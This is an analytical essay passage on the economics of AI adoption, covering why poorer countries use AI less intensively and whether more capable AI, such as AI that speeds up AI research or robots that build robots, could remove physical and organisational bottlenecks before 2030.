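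Adoption delays shrank faster outside the West than within it, but the gap in intensity of use widened. On the estimated trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, compared with 33% for one invented in 1920. Individual technologies vary widely around that trend, and about a third of the country-technology pairs gave no usable estimate. Together, the two patterns account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western countries and the rest since 1820. Delays mattered most in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth.

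The internet, the closest precedent for AI, had the shortest delay in the study but an average gap in intensity. AI looks similar so far. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries.

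Those are shares of internet users, so a lack of internet access can't explain the gap. The upper-middle-income figure is low partly because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where people use Chinese chatbots. Frequency of use differs too. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) put it at under 0.4 visits a month per internet user in middle-income countries and nearly three in high-income ones.

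### What an hour saved is worth

Generative AI mostly does work that people do at a computer, and poorer countries have less of that work. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It could assist with another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, which leaves about four-fifths of workers there, including most farmers, builders and market traders, with little direct use for it at work.

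The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of that difference to wider adoption in advanced economies, so the mix of jobs explains only part of it.

Wages help explain why even office workers adopt AI less. Suppose two offices can buy the same AI subscription, which costs $20 a month per worker and saves each worker five hours a month.

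| Per worker, each month | High-wage office | Low-wage office |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 | $20 |
| Time saved | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost of an hour's work | $30 | $2 |
| Value of the time saved | $150 | $10 |
| Gain or loss | $130 gain | $10 loss |

The subscription pays for itself only where an hour's work costs more than $4. Kenya's minimum wage was about $1.20 an hour in 2023, and workers there who labelled data for leading AI models earned $1.32 to $2.00. Robots are a poor investment in low-wage factories for the same reason.

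AI companies can solve part of this problem by charging less. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.60. That price lowers the break-even wage in the example to about 90 cents an hour. Discounts are harder to offer on agents because every task uses a lot of computing. If an agent uses $1.50 of computing to save half an hour, the high-wage office gains $13.50 and the low-wage office loses 50 cents. Cheap chatbots could therefore bring the share of people using AI in poorer countries closer to that in rich ones, while the gap in how heavily they use it grows.

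High interest rates discourage firms from making the other investments they need to use AI. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on a computer, training and digital records, and earns an extra $400 a year for four years. If the owner can borrow at 8%, those earnings are worth $1,325 today, more than the shop spent. At 30%, a rate that many small borrowers in poor countries face, they are worth only $866. In the World Bank's surveys of firms, the main reasons for not adopting AI or expanding its use were a lack of information and finance.

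### Small firms, scarce skills and paper records

Nearly 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Someone in each firm has to find a use for AI and learn how to check the results. If that takes 40 hours, a firm with 100 clerks who each save an hour a week recovers the time in two working days. A sole trader who saves an hour a week needs 40 weeks.

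Among firms of similar size, the gap in AI adoption between countries is small. In World Bank surveys, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the surveys covered only registered non-farm firms with at least five employees. They missed most workplaces in the poorer countries, and adoption in those workplaces is probably much lower.

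Even the surveyed firms in developing economies do much of their work away from computers. About nine in ten of these firms use messaging apps, but only about three in ten of their workers use a computer every day. An assistant that answers on WhatsApp therefore suits them better than AI built into office software.

Skills will improve slowly. In 2024, 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text, and those children will be 16 in 2030. Specialists who can adapt AI to local needs are scarce too, and foreign employers compete for them. In the first half of 2025, the share of online job advertisements that mentioned AI skills was more than five times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones.

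AI also needs information it can read, and many governments in developing economies keep theirs in paper files, old computer systems and the memories of their staff. Scanning is the easier part, and low wages make it cheap. Scanning two million land records at two minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, or 33 people working for a year, and cost roughly $133,000 at $2 an hour. AI can then read many of the scans, but officials still have to decide what to do when two records name different owners of the same field, and that can take a court case.

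### The World Bank's four Cs and the case for small AI

The World Bank's 2025 framework groups what a country needs for AI under four headings, the "four Cs":

- Connectivity is reliable internet access, electricity and devices.
- Compute is affordable access to chips, data centres and cloud services.
- Context is data, content and applications that fit local languages and conditions.
- Competency is digital skills, both for using AI and for building with it.

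Countries can rent computing power from abroad, as the World Bank's 2026 report *Compute* points out, but it is harder to import AI that suits local conditions. The report describes a British model for identifying patients with suspected COVID-19 that was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. Another AI tool, which checks photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected more than 20% of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

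The framework is a useful checklist, but it leaves out wages, credit and firm size. The 2025 report attributes low adoption to market failures rather than a lack of usefulness. Some of those failures are real. For example, a hundred farmers might together gain enough from a good crop adviser to pay for it, even though no single farmer would buy one. But an office that turns down a $20 subscription because it would save only $10 of labour is making a sensible decision, and better connections or training won't change that unless they also help the office save more hours.

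The World Bank recommends "small AI", by which it means a model small enough to run on a phone, a tool for one narrow task, or a large model that people reach by voice or text from a basic phone. Nuru, for example, diagnoses diseased crop leaves on a phone without an internet connection, and was more accurate than agricultural advisers. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues that developing countries don't need large models or big data centres to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

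He is probably right about the first benefits, because narrow tools are cheap to run and fairly easy to test. But someone has to build and maintain a separate tool for each task, and an app that recognises leaf disease can't help a farmer with accounts or a loan application. General models are also getting cheaper so quickly that they may replace some narrow tools within a few years, at least where people have a signal.

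The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that, if governments act quickly, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This is hard to reconcile with the growth estimates in the report it announces. In the most optimistic estimate, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, which would make their economies about 8% larger after ten years than they would be without AI. Growth in advanced economies rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, which would make them about 26% larger.

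### What happened when people got an AI adviser

Where experts are scarce, people without AI often get no help, so the value of a clerk's time is a poor measure of what AI is worth. Trials in Ghana and Kenya have found large gains in some cases and none in others.

In Ghana, pupils practised mathematics with Rori, an AI tutor that works by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months produced nearly an extra year of learning, for about $5 per pupil. A human tutor paid $2 an hour would cost $70 for the same roughly 35 hours. The pupils used Rori on top of their normal lessons, while the comparison group had only the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice that a workbook might also have provided.

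In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, published the results. But seeking care helps only if the clinic has staff and medicines.

Business advice was less successful. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some owners a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the assistant made no clear difference to revenue or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both the stronger and the struggling owners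 asked the assistant for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems. The World Bank adds that the stronger owners were better at choosing and applying the answers.

The difference between the tutor and the business assistant makes sense, because a maths exercise has a right answer and the tutor can correct a pupil immediately. A shopkeeper who cuts prices on the assistant's advice may not learn for months whether the advice was good. AI can supply knowledge that people lack, but they often need some knowledge already to judge what it tells them.

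AI has also performed worse than existing methods. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods. In Nigeria, a medical assistant tended to recommend more laboratory tests than local conditions justified. Such mistakes are hard to anticipate because there has been so little testing. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

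### Can poor countries skip stages?

Mobile money is the usual example of a poor country skipping a stage of development. The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007, and within three years most Kenyan households used it, although many had never had a bank account. A customer gives cash to a local shopkeeper acting as an agent and gets the same amount as an electronic balance. The customer can then send that balance by phone to someone else, who can collect cash from another agent.

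M-Pesa worked on the basic phones people already owned, and it replaced slow and risky ways of sending money, such as giving an envelope of cash to a bus driver. Safaricom had most of Kenya's mobile customers and a network of airtime sellers who could become agents. The central bank let Safaricom start the service without first becoming a bank. Each new user also made the service more useful to everyone else. M-Pesa could fail without those conditions. In South Africa, where far more people already had bank accounts, it attracted few regular users and closed in 2016.

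| What helped mobile money | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Works on a basic phone | Yes for advice by voice or text, but not for most office work |
| Replaces a costly or risky alternative | Yes where experts are scarce, much less where it replaces cheap labour |
| Becomes more useful as others join | Only slightly |
| Users can see at once that it worked | Sometimes, but bad advice can look like good advice |
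| Needs little change in how people work | Yes for simple questions, no for most of the gains in firms |

AI advice could spread quickly in poor countries even before they have enough teachers, doctors and farm advisers. AI that changes how a firm or ministry works has less of this advantage, because it still depends on records, skills and managers.

Poor countries skipped landlines, but that hasn't led them to use the internet as intensively as rich ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies. They estimated that developing economies used mobile phones and the internet only about 43% and 44% as intensively as advanced economies. They also estimated that developing economies used 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively, which they call compelling evidence of "technological leapfrogging", or skipping stages.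 But for mobile networks they counted everyone covered by a signal, whether or not those people used it.

### The United Arab Emirates, India and Kenya

In the United Arab Emirates, AI adoption is limited mainly by how quickly organisations change their work. Almost three-quarters of working-age people already use AI, so finding new users can't raise adoption much further. Office wages are high enough to make subscriptions worth their price, and the country has developed its own Arabic models, called Falcon. American export licences affect its plans to sell computing power to others, but local firms can already get more AI than most of them know how to use.

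The main limit on AI adoption in India is probably its low value in most people's work. Mobile data and AI subscriptions are cheap, and the government's subsidised chips seem to exceed what approved projects need. But nearly half of India's workers are in farming, and most of the others work in very small businesses. India's software and outsourcing companies are an exception. Generative AI has already reduced job advertisements there for the white-collar work it can do most easily, especially at entry level.

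Indian farmers can still benefit from AI without buying it. In the state of Telangana, AI-generated weather forecasts helped farmers make better decisions about what to produce and how much to invest. A government can pay for one good forecast and share it with millions of people, who don't need a subscription or the skill to use a chatbot.

Kenya has useful AI services too. Its courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has increased the chance of a settlement. For individuals, though, the main obstacle is still the price of a smartphone. Mobile money makes phones easier to buy because sellers can collect small payments from customers without bank accounts. M-KOPA, a Nairobi company, already sells smartphones this way, with daily instalments. Once more people have smartphones, low wages and uneven skills will probably limit how much they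 gain from AI at work.

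## Could more capable AI remove these limits before 2030?

More capable AI will probably ease the shortage of computing power before 2030, because developers can run more efficient models on existing chips. It could also speed up work on factories, power lines and robots. But most of the physical capacity that opens by 2030 has to be under construction by 2028, which leaves little time for AI to speed it up.

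### How slow steps set the pace

Suppose a job takes 100 days and AI does 80 of those days' work 100 times faster. The 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 stay the same, so the job takes 20.8 days. It runs only about 4.8 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains.

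| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI has greatly sped up 80% of a 100-day job, making that part ten times faster again saves less than a day, while halving the time for the remaining 20% saves ten days. Extending AI to more of the work also helps far more than making it faster. Going from 80% to 99% of the work raises the maximum overall speedup from 5 times to 100 times.

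The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that all are required. In practice, some steps overlap, and a developer can sometimes skip one, for example by choosing a site that already has a grid connection. Such workarounds often save more time than speeding up a step that was already quick.

### When one input can't replace another

Economists reach a similar result with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which also explains why faster coding raised software releases so little. If an input with a share p of total cost becomes A times as plentiful and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

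(p × A^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − p)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The formula doesn't work when σ is exactly 1, but values close to 1 give results close to A^p. The table shows what happens when an input with an 80% share becomes 100 times as plentiful.

| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 40 times |
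| 2 | 67 times |

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy therefore depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks and find that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

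Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, so the tasks that machines can't do act as "weak links". Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer, because someone still has to decide what the software should do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix instantly but can't choose which one to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

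The same model can give very different forecasts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a model in which output is 4% higher by 2040. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues for at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come earlier. The model describes the effects of automating tasks, but it can't establish how soon AI will be able to do them.

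### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. The team reviewed internal test results, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

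The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that conclusion is.

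Even inside an AI company, slow steps offset much of the gain from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

Models improve because developers use more computing to train them and find more efficient methods. If each normally accounts for half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. If methods normally account for two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

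Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of each. Tripling that progress with the same computing would take nine times the labour. Because researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates roughly ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. By her estimate, researchers who work ten times faster only double the pace of progress.

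Cotra's square-root rule assumes σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, with labour and experiments still equally important, extra labour could at most double progress in methods, which is too little to double overall progress. So if METR's estimate is right, either AI researchers can replace experiments with careful thought fairly easily, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

Faster research could ease the computing shortage within months. If demand for tokens grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand will probably overtake supply in the second half of 2027. If more efficient models raised supply growth to 6.8-fold a year, demand would not overtake supply until August 2030. But cheaper tokens would also attract new uses. If these raised demand growth to 13-fold a year, demand would overtake supply in the autumn of 2028.

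### More from the same chip factories

AI could also shorten chip design. If a chip takes twelve months to design and four to manufacture, cutting design to one month would shorten the total from sixteen months to five. Companies could then release improved chips about three times as often. That would raise the computing power of each chip, but designers would still compete for the same limited supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

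Better quality control might increase memory output without a new factory. If each layer of a 12-layer HBM stack has a 99% chance of being sound, about 89% of stacks work. If AI helped engineers raise that chance to 99.9%, about 99% of stacks would work, and the same wafers would yield about 11% more HBM. Memory makers could plausibly achieve improvements like this before 2030, but they already work hard to reduce defects and have probably made the easiest improvements.

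A new memory factory takes two to three years to build, so a company has to start one by about 2027 for it to supply many chips in 2030. If AI becomes very good at managing construction only in 2029, it will be too late to help build those factories, though it could help with later ones.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, makes the boldest case that AI will overcome physical limits. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and expresses limited confidence in it. The paper describes three stages.

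| Stage | What changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI plans the work and advises each worker | Physical output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots do all the physical work, including making robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines build a wide range of things | Doubling might eventually take days or weeks |

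Forethought expects these changes to begin after AI has started to accelerate AI research, and to move more slowly. Thinking tasks are easier to automate because companies have more data about them and can avoid the difficulties of the physical world. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, while making millions of robots takes years.

AI-directed labour needs no new machines, so it could begin before 2030. Workers would wear phones or cameras, and AI would monitor their work and suggest improvements. Forethought estimates that this could roughly double workers' productivity and make firms three times as well organised. If office staff changing jobs also doubled the number of manual workers, the combined increase would be 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to ten.

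Gains that large by 2030 look very unlikely. The best firms are productive partly because they have better machines and locations, which advice can't provide. Before millions of office workers could move into manual jobs, AI would have to replace them and someone would have to retrain them, within about three years. Many employees would also object to constant filming. An improvement of 20% or 30% on construction sites and in factories seems more realistic, though that would still be unusually fast.

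Better advice also cannot shorten every part of a project. Suppose a grid connection takes five years: 12 months for engineers' studies, 24 months for permits and land, and 24 months for equipment and construction. The table shows when a developer who applies in January 2027 would get power.

| | Total wait | Power arrives |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 months | January 2032 |
| AI does the studies 100 times faster | 48 months | January 2031 |
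| Factories and building crews also work twice as fast | 36 months | January 2030 |
| Permits and land also take half the time | 24 months | January 2029 |

AI could speed up the studies almost immediately, but faster studies alone wouldn't bring the power before the end of 2030. Doubling the speed of factories and crews is much harder, and halving permit times depends mainly on legislators, officials and landowners.

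### Robots that build robots

In Forethought's second stage, robots make more robots, which then make more themselves. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought estimates that the stock could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One of its two calculations starts with a $100,000 humanoid that does the work of an American earning $40,000 a year. Working day and night triples the robot's output, and AI direction doubles it again, so the robot produces $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. However, robots would need new factories, which take one to two years to build and cost far more than renting existing space. This raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labour for design and management lowers it to about a year.

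Forethought also compares the annual output of American factories with the value of their buildings and machines. The output is worth about half as much, so at that rate factories could reproduce themselves in two years, or perhaps one with better management.

Both estimates assume robots that can do every physical task, which today's robots can't. Even if such robots existed, doubling their number every year would be slower than the growth in humanoid shipments in 2026, which were doubling about every eight months in factories that people built and largely run. Robots that build robots would matter more later, once there were too few people to keep production growing that fast.

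Growth could also accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling in the number of robots takes a year. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the total time approaches two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the total approaches ten years. If robots could do everything by the end of 2027, growth would therefore become extremely fast between the end of 2029 and the end of 2037, unless materials or energy limited it first. A start in 2027 is very unlikely, since robots still fail at many household tasks.

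### The case that people set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting small effects from AI. In their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

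"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organisations. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can release a better model in a few months, but a company still has to turn it into a product that a hospital can use, and the hospital has to decide to use it and change its routines. If these later stages still take years, faster invention shortens the total time only slightly. Factory owners similarly gained little from electric motors until they changed their buildings.

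In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani as a successor to their earlier work. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. If discovery takes four of the ten years needed to bring a drug to patients, making it instant would still leave six years, so the drug would arrive only 1.7 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard the length of trials as fixed. They want researchers to ask how regulators could make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations. This makes their argument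 less pessimistic than it first appears, but reform takes time too, and a law passed in 2029 would change little by 2030.

AI could also make reorganisation cheaper. It can convert old records, document how a department works, write new software and train staff, which are some of the main costs that keep firms from changing. This is probably the best reason to expect organisations to adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity. Cheaper reorganisation doesn't help much where the delay comes from a manager who fears blame or a law that requires a person's signature.

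### Where the two sides disagree

Forethought and Kapoor et al. both expect AI to become much more capable. They disagree about whether it will be good at work that is hard to check, and about how long slow steps will stay slow once AI has sped up the steps around them.

On the first question, results since 2025 support both sides. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length had doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than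 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

The way developers train models may explain the difference. They let models attempt many problems and reward success, which works well when a program can check a proof or run some code. It works less well when nobody knows for months whether a decision was good, as with a company's strategy or a new research direction. The gap hasn't closed yet, but it could before 2030 if developers find other ways to train such judgement.

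AI also seems to manage shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Naam compares real work with estimates derived from a general capability index. But a large gap is believable, since real requests often leave out information that a test would include.

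There is less evidence on the second question, how long slow steps stay slow. As AI gets faster, companies and governments lose more from each remaining delay, so they have a stronger reason to remove it. Some companies have already let AI review code or agreed to flexible grid connections. But breast-screening programmes have been slow to adopt AI despite a large successful trial.

### What past forecasts got wrong

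Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too cautious, and anyone who expects slow progress has to explain why. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

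| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
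| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Not large yet | Not large yet |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers considered extreme, has been among the most accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

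Most of these measures concern capability and revenue. Revenue shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it, but a fairly small number of heavy users can supply much of that revenue. The share of work tasks is the only measure of how widely people use AI at work, and it exceeded the forecast by a factor of 1.4, compared with almost three for FrontierMath. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is a good reason to expect capabilities to keep improving faster than most people think, but it is little guide to how quickly hospitals, grids or small firms will change.

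Waiting times for equipment have mostly grown longer, which suggests that AI is not yet loosening its physical limits. By July 2026 GE Vernova was taking turbine reservations for 2031, and in the autumn memory makers forecast a later end to the chip shortage than they had in the spring. So far, better AI has increased demand for chips and power faster than it has helped anyone produce them.
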